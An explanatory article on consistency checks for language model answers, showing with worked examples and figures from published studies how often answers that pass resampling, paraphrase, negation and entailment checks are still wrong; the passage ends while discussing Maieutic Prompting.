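# How often language model answers that pass consistency checks are still wrong

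## What a consistency check is and which error rates can be reported

Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Someone who has the correct answers can find the errors by checking the model's answers against them. Often nobody has them, because the question is about the future, an expert's time costs too much, or the model answers more questions than people could read. A consistency check instead compares the model's answers with one another and passes those that agree to some stated degree. Developers can use such checks to decide which answers to release and which to send to a person for review.

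Consistency checks rely on the idea that a model that has learned a fact will keep giving the same answer, while a model that is guessing will give several. This holds often enough to make the checks useful, but it fails when a model gives the same false answer every time, because that answer passes. Researchers have measured how many wrong answers pass for several subjects and model sizes, but they used different checks and divided by different totals, so some terms must be defined before their figures can be compared.

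### Four checks on one question

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra, but whoever runs the check does not know that.

A resampling check asks the model the same question repeatedly, perhaps ten times. The answers can differ because a model normally draws each next word at random from a range of probable ones, and a setting called the temperature controls how far it strays from the most probable. If the rule requires 80% agreement and the model answers "Sydney" eight times or more, the answer passes. Stricter versions require all the answers to agree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and compared them with the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always takes the most probable word. They counted two answers as equivalent if each entailed the other. A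 wrong answer is a self-consistent error if all sixteen answers are equivalent.

The pass rule can matter as much as the number of samples. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu, 2025) compared free-text answers to cybersecurity questions using four measures of textual similarity, and called a model consistent on a question if 80% of response pairs passed. Two of the measures depend on character order, so responses with the same content can fail because their wording differs.

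A paraphrase check asks the same question in different words, such as "Which city is the capital of Australia?" and "Name Australia's capital city," and tests whether the answers match. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) defines consistency using fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model is inconsistent if it completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC. The definition explicitly does not require consistent answers to be correct.

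In a negation check, a model answers two separate questions, for example whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and whether it is false that Sydney is the capital. It passes if it answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and fails if it gives the same answer to both.

An entailment check tests whether a model accepts something that follows from its answer. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it should also accept that the capital lies on the coast, because Sydney does. A model that answers "no" to "Does the capital of Australia lie on the coast?" contradicts itself and fails. If it answers "yes", it passes, even though both answers are wrong. The check can also use a longer chain of inference. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives the example that a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal.

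Some models give probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, and the same rules then become equations or inequalities. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) write F(P) for the probability that a model gives to a statement P. Negation requires F(P) + F(not P) = 1. Paraphrase requires F(P) = F(Q) when P and Q mean the same. Entailment, which they call consequence, requires F(P) ≤ F(Q) when P implies Q. Since no real model follows these rules exactly, they allow some tolerance and count a pair as failing when the violation is at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its negation 60%. They also point out that a bad forecaster can easily satisfy some of the rules. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes both negation and paraphrase.

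The Sydney model can pass all four checks. Its answers fit together, and none of them mentions Canberra.

### The two-by-two table and the rates drawn from it

Once someone marks the answers, each one falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it passed the check and whether it was right. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a check might pass 840 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones.

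| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Fails the check | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The residue is the 60 wrong answers in the top row. (That 60 right answers fail is a coincidence of the example.) Three percentages describe those 60 answers, and all three are correct:

- 6% of all answers are wrong and pass (60 of 1,000).
- 6.7% of passing answers are wrong (60 of 900). This is the error rate among passing answers.
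- 60% of wrong answers pass (60 of 100). This is the share of errors that pass.

A person who sees only the released answers needs the 6.7%, which is the chance that a given one of them is wrong. Before any check, 10% of all answers were wrong, so the check has removed about a third of the risk per answer. A person choosing between checks will care more about the 60%, which is the share of wrong answers that pass. The 6% is the easiest of the three to misread because it looks like an error rate for released answers, but its denominator includes unreleased answers too. The ratio between the 6.7% and the 6% grows as a check becomes stricter and passes fewer answers.

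Papers on error detection often report none of the three and instead give AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) studied agreement-based filters on finance questions in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They ask evaluators to disclose the error rate among passing answers, the share of errors that pass, and the share of those passing errors in which every variant of the question got the same wrong answer. They also advise anyone using a filter in a new subject to grade a small sample first.

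Such a sample supplies everything that the general formula needs. Let e be the base error rate, m the share of errors that pass, and a the share of right answers that pass. Of all answers, e·m are wrong and pass, and (1 − e)·a are right and pass. The error rate among passing answers, r, is the wrong part divided by the sum:

r = e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)·a)

In the example e is 0.10, m is 0.60 and a is 840/900, or 0.933, which gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.84) = 0.067. Dividing the wrong part by the right part shows what the check contributes:

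r / (1 − r) = [e / (1 − e)] × (m / a)

Before the check, the odds that an answer is wrong are e / (1 − e), here 1 to 9. Passing the check multiplies these odds by m/a, the pass rate of wrong answers divided by the pass rate of right ones. Here m/a is 0.64, so the odds fall to 1 to 14. If wrong answers pass as often as right ones, m equals a and the odds stay the same. Repeating the question a hundred times does not help either if wrong answers survive the repetition as often as right ones.

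The formula also shows why a figure from one subject can mislead in another where the questions are harder or easier. If m and a stay at the values above, 0.6% of passing answers are wrong at a base error rate of 1%, and 30% are wrong at a base error rate of 40%. In practice m and a also change with the questions, so this comparison is a simplification.

Published studies often omit one of the three inputs, and a is the most awkward one to lack. Without it, we can still calculate a lower bound on r. Since a cannot exceed 1, r is at least e·m / (e·m + 1 − e), which is 6.25% in the example. The more right answers the check rejects, the further the true rate is above this bound.

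### Why a failure proves an error and a pass does not

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops the logic of these tests for cases where people cannot grade the answers. Its rule is that if the questions are related in a certain way, the true answers must also be related in a certain way, whatever those answers are. For example, if a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win without surviving it. If the model breaks this rule, people can tell before the tournament that at least one of its forecasts is wrong.

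Software testers call a method sound if every fault it reports is real, and complete if it reports every fault there is. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness, keeping to rules that always hold and accepting that they would find fewer errors. Passing a check therefore doesn't show that an answer is right. True answers always satisfy the rule, but so do many false ones, including "Sydney" and "on the coast". They list this as a limitation, warning that finding no violations does not show that a model has no faults.

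The asymmetry also applies outside language models. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) describes it for two experts who take the same test. If their answers differ, at least one of them has made a mistake, but if their answers are identical, they could share any score, including zero. In the cybersecurity study by Patwardhan and colleagues, a model called Bloom returned the same text whenever they repeated a prompt. It was therefore perfectly consistent at every threshold, and they left it out of their charts because the check gave no information about it.

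Passing a consistency check can still be evidence that an answer is correct. In the worked example, it lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 6.7%. The size of this drop has to be measured because it cannot be deduced.

Even a sound check can fail a correct answer, because a violation proves that at least one answer in the set is wrong but does not show which one. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a question about US senators that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature zero but got wrong in several samples at a higher temperature. The disagreement reveals real errors in the samples, but a filter that discards the original answer because of it discards a correct one. Soundness also requires that the questions be related in the way the rule assumes. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their paraphrases and checked them by hand, but acknowledge that a few may describe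 slightly different events.

They tried the method on three tasks. The first was chess, where programs have long outplayed people. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights leaves the game unchanged, so an engine's evaluation should stay the same. They tested this on 200,000 generated positions with Leela Chess Zero, whose evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Stockfish, which uses a different search method, also broke every rule they tested.

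For forecasting, they assembled 380 questions with 1,220 variants and put them to two OpenAI models of the time. They took 279 questions from Autocast, an existing forecasting dataset, and created the other 101, partly by prompting GPT-4. Besides negation and paraphrase, they tested monotonicity (the forecast men's 100-metre world record must not get slower in later years) and Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong.

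| Share of tests with a strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The legal task covered human rights cases and bail. Rewording a random fact of a case had little effect on the predictions of a classifier trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but rewording the fact to which it gave most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused the suspect bail but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse.

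These are all rates of failing the check, so they give only the pass and fail totals in the two-by-two table. GPT-4 avoided a strong violation on 89% of the negation pairs, but nobody could tell at the time how many of those forecasts were wrong. Measuring how many answers pass a check but are still wrong requires both the check and an answer key.

### Repeating a question and asking a related one

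Most studies that measured both consistency and correctness used resampling, the easiest check to run because it needs no new questions. Paraphrases, negations and implications have to be written and then verified. Paleka and colleagues used an additional model call for each set of questions to reject those that lacked the intended logical form. In their review *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) distinguish output-based sampling, which repeats one prompt, from input-based sampling, which varies it. They add that researchers share no single definition of consistency, and that sampling at a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency by making a model use words it would normally avoid.

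Resampling and related-question checks can give opposite results on the same answer. The *SAC3* paper shows this with the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" The number is prime, but the model said three times that it was not, giving false divisors each time, so a resampling check on the yes-or-no answer would pass the error. The same model said yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, and to two other rewordings, so a paraphrase check would have caught the error.

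To measure how far the two kinds of test overlap, Fluri and colleagues reran their paraphrase experiment with the identical question asked four times. Randomness alone accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. The related-question checks also differ from one another. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared the mismatch between a model's answers to a statement and to its complement with the change in its answers under rewording, using several open models. The mismatch was larger for every model, with and without supporting evidence in the prompt.

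## Facts asked in several wordings

In 2021, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* introduced ParaRel, a set of facts from Wikipedia with several wordings for each. The models it tested are obsolete, but its figures show what a study must publish for readers to calculate how often consistent answers are wrong.

### Fill-in-the-blank facts

ParaRel covers 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Each relation has several sentence patterns with gaps for the subject and the answer, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y". The researchers began with one pattern per relation from an older test. They added correct paraphrases from an automatic collection, looked for more in Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the answer of a known fact, and wrote others themselves. Two more experts corrected the list and dropped any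 pattern they could not agree on, which left 328. Graduate students compared 156 of the paraphrases with the original patterns and accepted 95.5%.

The researchers gave the patterns to several versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models that fill in a blank in a sentence rather than hold conversations. They made each model choose from a list of possible answers for the relation, such as cities for birthplaces. They measured consistency only on the 31 relations where each subject has one right answer. A country can border several others, so two different answers about its neighbours may both be right.

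| Model | Accuracy in the original wording | Pairs of wordings with matching answers | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| Most common answer every time | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

Accuracy and "right in every wording" are shares of facts, while the matching figure is a share of pairs of wordings. Subtracting the 29.5% of facts that BERT-large gets right in every wording from its 61.1% of matching pairs therefore does not give its share of consistent errors. For example, a relation with nine patterns has 36 pairs for every fact. If BERT-large completes eight of the nine patterns correctly, the fact adds 28 matching pairs, all of them right, but does not count as right in every wording.

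Two other published figures give a rough estimate of how often matching answers are wrong. BERT-large failed to find the right answer in any wording for 34.3% of facts, and on those facts 48.1% of its pairs of answers matched, always on a wrong answer. Multiplying the two shares suggests that wrong matches make up about 16.5% of all pairs, or 27% of the pairs that matched. The true share is probably higher, because a model can also repeat a wrong answer to a fact that it gets right in another wording. For example, when asked who makes a certain Nissan car, BERT-large answered "Nissan" in one wording and "Renault" in two others. The estimate is also imprecise because each figure is an average over relations, and multiplying averages doesn't give the exact average of the products.

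The bottom row of the table, which needs no estimate, is for a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation. It passes every paraphrase check, and 76.9% of its passing answers are wrong. A trained model can also become more consistent but less accurate, depending on how it is trained. The researchers trained a smaller BERT to give matching answers on three relations, alongside ordinary fill-in-the-blank training, and tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the fill-in-the-blank training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

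### Consistent when right, inconsistent when wrong

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, argue that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. They score consistency separately for right and wrong answers.

The researchers first collected the model's free answer to a question. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct then wrote distractors that resembled it, and the researchers built 20 multiple-choice questions, each offering the original answer, three random distractors and "unsure". The consistency score is the share of the 20 in which the model picked its original answer, so picking at random would score 20%. Only the options change between questions, which makes the test closer to repeating the question than to paraphrasing it. However, if the original answer is wrong, the right one may appear among the distractors, giving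 the model a chance to switch that it would not get from plain repetition.

Zheng and colleagues took 3,000 questions from three public collections based on Wikipedia, whose facts were probably in the models' training data. They wrote another 3,000 about future events or invented people, such as where a fictional person held their wedding. No model could have learned the answers to these, so the only good response is to decline.

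The table shows six of the 26 models, each with four worked examples in its prompt. Two columns combine the published rates. One gives the share of the model's answers to learnable questions that were wrong, and the other gives the same share among only the answers it picked again in a multiple-choice question.

| Model | Wrong among all answers | Wrong answers picked again | Right answers picked again | Wrong among answers picked again | Wrong answers picked again, unlearnable questions |
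|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57% | 42% | 67% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50% | 56% | 82% | 40% | 45% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39% | 62% | 85% | 32% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 57% | 86% | 41% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 75% | 92% | 30% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32% | 57% | 85% | 24% | 20% |

The number after each Llama name is its count of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, in billions. Larger models made fewer errors on learnable questions but repeated a larger share of them, so passing a consistency check was weaker evidence that their answers were right. Passing one multiple-choice question multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by 0.67 for the smaller Llama 3 and by 0.82 for the larger one, whose error rate fell only from 35% to 30%. The trend with size is less clear on the unlearnable questions, where the 13-billion version of Llama 2 repeated its invented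 answers more often than the 70-billion one.

Across all 26 models, those that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.78. Low consistency on wrong answers also doesn't always indicate a good model. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was the least consistent on wrong answers, at 15%, but it repeated its right answers only 20% of the time. That is the rate expected by chance, so its choices carried no information about which answers were right.

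Every answer to an unlearnable question is wrong, including those that pass a consistency check. Llama 3 70B answered 74% of these questions and, on average, picked its invented answer again in 42% of the variants. When two of the four examples in the prompt were replaced with questions answered "unsure", it answered 12% and repeated its invented answers in 9% of the variants. It also became more hesitant about facts it knew, and its correct answers to learnable questions fell from 64% to 54%.

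### How many errors come from the wording

A wrong answer may come from misreading one particular sentence, and rewording that sentence may correct it. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) measured how often this happens in commonsense reasoning. In one type of problem, a model is told that a woman is throwing a bowling ball down an alley and that she is getting a strike. It must judge whether a further sentence, "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first", makes the strike more or less likely. In the other type, it picks the more plausible of two middle sentences for a short story. Crowdworkers wrote 7,782 valid paraphrases of 1,000 such problems.

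Their measure, P_C, is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two wordings of the same problem. There are only two possible answers, so a model that is wrong twice has given the same wrong answer twice. That makes it possible to calculate the residue from P_C and the accuracy A. Of all pairs, 1 − P_C contain one right and one wrong answer. In half of these the wrong answer comes first. Taking that half away from all the pairs whose first answer is wrong leaves those with two wrong answers:

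share of pairs wrong twice = (1 − A) − (1 − P_C) / 2

Suppose two models each get 80% of wordings right. The first gets either every wording of a problem right or every wording wrong. Its P_C, the share of pairs of wordings that are both right or both wrong, is 100%. It gets both wordings wrong in 20% of pairs, and a paraphrase check catches none of its errors. The second gets four out of five wordings right on every problem. Its P_C is 68%, and it gets both wordings wrong in only 4% of pairs, or 5.9% of the pairs counted in P_C.

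RoBERTa, fine-tuned on problems of the same kind, had the highest accuracy on three of the four problem sets. The researchers chose a mixture of easy and hard problems, so they weighted the accuracy and P_C figures below to represent the full test sets. The other two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Problem set | Accuracy | P_C | Wrong among matching pairs | Errors repeated in another wording |
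|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story explanations | 81.5% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 63% |
| Described scenes | 84.6% | 90.1% | 11.6% | 68% |
| Everyday events | 77.9% | 87.1% | 18.0% | 71% |
| Social norms | 87.8% | 91.9% | 8.9% | 67% |

About a third of RoBERTa's errors disappear when the same problem is worded differently. Wording does not explain the other two thirds, so a check that compares two wordings cannot catch them. The check still lowers the error rate on story explanations from 18.5% to 13.5%.

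Checking for consistency barely lowers the error rate of GPT-3 Curie, a small early version of GPT-3 that Srikanth and colleagues prompted with 36 examples. Its accuracy was between 51% and 53%, roughly what guessing would give, but its paraphrastic consistency (P_C) was 79% to 91%. Between 47% and 49% of its matching pairs of answers were wrong, about the same as its error rate before the check. A simple program that only counts words and short phrases was perfectly consistent on the story problems and right on 52.4% of them.

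### Free answers from newer models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions reworded by GPT-4.1-mini. The models, none of which is among the strongest of 2026, answered in their own words. The researchers turned off random sampling so that a change in the answer would come from the wording. Average accuracy usually differed by less than five percentage points between the original questions and the paraphrases, even though many individual answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

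Their figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, give an upper bound on the share of passing answers that are wrong. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 58 of 970 problems (6.0%) in the original wording. It was wrong in every wording on about 37 of those 58, and right in every wording on roughly three quarters of the problems it had originally solved. If all 37 wrong answers passed the consistency check, 5.2% of passing answers would be wrong. The actual rate could be lower, because a model that is wrong in every wording may give different wrong numbers and so fail the check.

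| Model | Error rate before the check | Right answers that stay right | Wrong answers that stay wrong | Highest possible error rate among passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 74.1% | 63.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.4% | 53.1% | 31.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.2% | 50.1% | 40.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 37.3% | 35.9% | 33.7% | 35.8% |

Requiring agreement in every wording would reject a quarter of GPT-4.1's right answers. The bounds are rough, because the rates used here imply that GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results on about 27% of GSM8K problems, while Faghih and colleagues report 15% elsewhere in the same paper.

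Each answer to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was marked correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4.1-mini, which seldom declined to answer, was correct in every wording on 8.4% of questions and incorrect in every wording on at least 60%. Its correct answers were less stable. When its first answer was correct, its answer to at least one other wording received a different mark 44% of the time, compared with 23% when its first answer was not correct.

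These marks are not enough to calculate the error rate among passing answers, because a model that names a different wrong person for each wording is marked incorrect every time but would fail a paraphrase check. The calculation needs a record of the model's wrong answers, which Zhang, Gondara and Novikova used in their finance study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Stability across wordings can still be a useful signal. Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues wrote paraphrases of factual questions by hand and combined consistency with other measures to predict whether a model would answer correctly (*Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, 2023). Their predictions for five models were significantly better than the baselines.

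### Paraphrases that change the question

All these counts assume that the different wordings mean the same thing. If someone rewords "What is the capital of Australia?" as "What is the main city of Australia?", a model that answers both correctly says "Canberra" and then "Sydney" and fails the check, while a model that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital answers "Sydney" twice and passes.

In the previous section's worked example, 840 right answers and 60 wrong ones passed, so 6.7% of passing answers were wrong. If one question in five had a paraphrase like this, and only the right answers failed because of it, 672 right answers would pass and the rate would rise to 8.2%. If the wrong answers failed just as often, the rate would stay at 6.7%, but the check would reject more right and wrong answers.

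A study that marks every wording against the original answer key has a related problem. If a rewording changes the correct answer, a model that answers it correctly will be marked wrong, and the study will record an error caused by rewording. Srikanth and colleagues rejected a paraphrase of this kind. The original problem was whether it is okay to cancel a job interview, with the added sentence "You are too lazy to get out of bed." One crowdworker changed the sentence to say that the person felt sick and couldn't get up, which is a much better reason to cancel.

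*Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a judge model to reject paraphrases that add questions, conditions or information, or that change the people, times, places, numbers or relationships in the original. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) trained a separate model to detect paraphrases and discarded any rewording it did not recognise as one. Its questions came from TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite common misconceptions. Srikanth and colleagues considered automatic entailment tests too strict for their purpose, because a paraphrase can differ slightly in meaning and still leave the reasoning problem intact, as with "The man saved 10% with a coupon" and "The man got a discount". One of them therefore checked every paraphrase by hand.

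Faghih and colleagues required both a judge model and an entailment model to approve each paraphrase. People then assessed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92.4% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA questions. Even 92.4% agreement can be a problem when a rule requires answers to match across every wording. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty and the faults fell at random, nearly half of all questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty one.

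They tested the effect by requiring a second judge, GPT-5, to approve the GSM8K paraphrases as well, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. They concluded that the pattern of results was unchanged, which was true for weaker models. With Llama 3 8B, the share of problems on which the original result differed from the majority result across wordings fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%, but with GPT-4.1-mini it fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. A model that seldom changes its answer has few real failures, so faulty paraphrases can cause a large share of the failures a study counts.

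Paraphrases can also be too similar to the original question. Asking a near-copy is little different from asking the same question twice, so more wrong answers will pass the check. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. Srikanth and colleagues found that human paraphrases differed more from the original in vocabulary and sentence structure than 7,295 paraphrases written by two language models. RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine-written paraphrases in three of the four problem sets.

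## Statements checked against their negations and implications

Checking a model's answers against their negations and implications can catch a wrong answer that the model repeats in every wording of a question but contradicts elsewhere. Some wrong answers still pass, and for simple sets of statements we can count how many.

### Counting the answer patterns that pass

A model that labels a statement and its negation "true" or "false" can give four possible pairs of answers. Two of these pairs pass a negation check, one with both answers right and the other with both wrong.

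With n unrelated statements and their negations, the model gives 2n true-or-false answers, so there are 2^(2n) possible patterns. To pass, it must give each statement and its negation opposite answers, which leaves one free choice per statement and so 2^n passing patterns. Only one of these is entirely correct.

Checking implications excludes more answer patterns. Suppose a bridge is 450 metres long and a model judges whether it is longer than 1,000 metres, longer than 900 metres, and so on down to 100 metres. Each of these ten statements implies the next, so to pass the check, a model that answers "true" to one must answer "true" to all that follow. A passing pattern depends only on where the answers switch from "false" to "true". The switch can come before the first statement, after the last, or in any of the nine gaps between them, which gives eleven patterns. In a chain of n statements,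 n + 1 of the 2^n possible patterns pass.

| Set of questions | Possible patterns | Patterns that pass | Right patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings of one statement | 1,024 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten options, exactly one of them true | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| Chain of ten statements, each implying the next | 1,024 | 11 | 1 |
| Ten unrelated statements and their negations | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1 |

Each pattern of answers about the bridge that passes the check corresponds to a range of lengths. A model that answers as if the bridge were 750 metres long makes three errors and passes. A single error passes only at "longer than 400 metres" or "longer than 500 metres", where the correct answer switches from true to false. A single error anywhere else implies that the bridge is longer than one length but not longer than a shorter one. Asking about the ten negations as well doesn't catch the errors that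 pass if the model correctly reverses every answer.

These counts show that wrong answers can pass, but not how often they do, because a model does not produce all patterns equally often. As with paraphrases, the rate depends on how often the model gets both questions wrong. If a model is wrong about 10% of statements and 10% of their negations, 1.2% of passing pairs are wrong when the errors are independent, and 10% are wrong when the model always gets both questions right or both wrong.

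### Systems that remove contradictions

Some researchers have built systems that change a model's answers until few contradictions remain. Their results show how often the revised answers are still wrong.

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked Macaw, a question-answering model, about 12,525 simple statements on 85 animals and plants, such as "A poodle is a dog." They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A program called a constraint solver then searched for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty. Each broken rule and each reversed answer added a penalty, which was larger for reversing more confident answers. For example, Macaw had called a pine both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver reversed "vertebrate" because Macaw had also called the pine a tree, so reversing "plant" would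 have broken other rules.

Two later systems reduced the need for handwritten rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, which uses a separate model to judge whether one answer entails or contradicts another. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, which has the language model supply the rules. REFLEX prompts the model to explain why each option in a multiple-choice question might be true, checks whether the model accepts each explanation, and repeats the process on the explanations. This produces a network of more than 350 statements per question on average, which a solver then makes consistent.

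All three studies measure consistency as the share of rules whose conclusion the system accepts, among those whose condition it accepts. For REFLEX, accuracy is essentially the share of questions answered correctly. The other two use F1, which combines precision (the share of statements labelled true that are true) with recall (the share of true statements that the system labels true).

| System and test | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy or F1 before | Accuracy or F1 after |
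|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, solver only | 72.5% | 96.0% | 69.3% (F1) | 85.8% (F1) |
| BeliefBank, solver and earlier answers in the prompt | 72.5% | 97.0% | 69.3% (F1) | 86.6% (F1) |
| ConCoRD, Macaw large | 83.5% | 92.0% | 83.1% (F1) | 91.4% (F1) |
| ConCoRD, Macaw 3B | 87.1% | 94.7% | 85.5% (F1) | 93.1% (F1) |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
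| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX removed between two thirds and three quarters of the rule violations, but accuracy changed by one percentage point at most. Between 20% and 25% of its answers were still wrong.

BeliefBank improved accuracy far more than REFLEX, probably because people had checked its rules. A rule that birds are not fish gives the solver a true fact in addition to the model's answers. REFLEX takes its rules from the model, so they can be as wrong as the answers. The BeliefBank test also favours answers that follow the rules, because the researchers labelled some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules the solver used.

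Even so, many errors remained in BeliefBank. Before the repair, Macaw labelled about 98% of the true statements true, but only about 54% of the statements it labelled true were true. The study doesn't report these figures for the repaired answers. If recall stayed at 98%, the final F1 of 86.6% implies that 22% of the statements labelled true were still false, even though the answers were 97% consistent.

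BeliefBank's results over time also show that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers asked the questions in ten batches. After the first batch, the solver had raised consistency from 73.2% to 98.2%, but F1 only from 69.2% to 72.3%. After the last, consistency had fallen slightly to 96.0%, while F1 had risen to 85.8%. When the researchers put randomly chosen earlier answers about the same animal or plant into the prompt and didn't use the solver, F1 rose from 69.3% to 77.8% while consistency stayed at about 72%.

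In ConCoRD, more consistent answers were sometimes less accurate. When Mitchell and colleagues ran their solver on Macaw large with the handwritten rules instead of the estimated ones, consistency rose from 92.0% to 93.4%, but F1 fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.

Removing a contradiction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linking those properties to cats together outweighed the rule against a rat being a cat, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". In another case, the prompt included an earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, and Macaw then changed its answer to "A poodle is a dog" from true to false, which was consistent with the earlier answer but also wrong.

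The same thing happened in REFLEX when the model was confident of a false premise. Asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, the model correctly rejected river deltas, but it also accepted that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water. The solver then changed the right answer to match the two wrong ones. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, some of which had more than one cause of failure. In about 30% the solver had failed to correct a false statement, and in roughly another 30% the model had not produced a rule needed to reach the right answer. About 10% had ambiguous wording and another 10% had more than one valid answer, so some of the errors may be in the answer key.

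A model can also be consistent by rejecting everything. If it answers "false" to every statement, it never breaks a rule of the form "if it is a dog, it has a tail", because it never accepts the condition. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues discouraged this by adding weaker rules in the opposite direction. For example, anything with a tail must be a dog, a cat or another listed animal.

Some published consistency scores don't count consistent errors. In a second experiment, on questions about images, Mitchell and colleagues reported "perfect consistency", the share of question groups in which every answer is right. ConCoRD raised it from 36.0% to 40.9% for one model and from 48.9% to 54.8% for another. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out groups whose wrong answers agree, but argue that in this dataset any wrong answer should create a contradiction. ConCoRD chose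 only between each model's two most probable answers. Neither was right for 17.6% of questions with the first model and 11.8% with the second, so ConCoRD could not have corrected those errors.

### Pairs of statements with opposite answers

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a negation check to decide which explanations to trust. The method asks GPT-3 why a statement might be true and why it might be false. It then asks whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true, and keeps the explanation if the two answers are opposite. Otherwise it asks for explanations of the explanation, up to a depth of two, and drops any branch that never leads to a statement that passes. A solver then uses the remaining explanations to choose the final answer.

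Compared with asking GPT-3 directly, the system raised accuracy from 58.1% to 72.5% on Com2Sense, a set of commonsense statements; from 54.1% to 69.5% on CSQA 2.0; and from 60.3% to 85.2% on CREAK, which tests facts about people and things. Jung and colleagues do not report how often answers contradicted each other with or without the system, but their Com2Sense test results can be used to estimate how many wrong answers pass a negation check.

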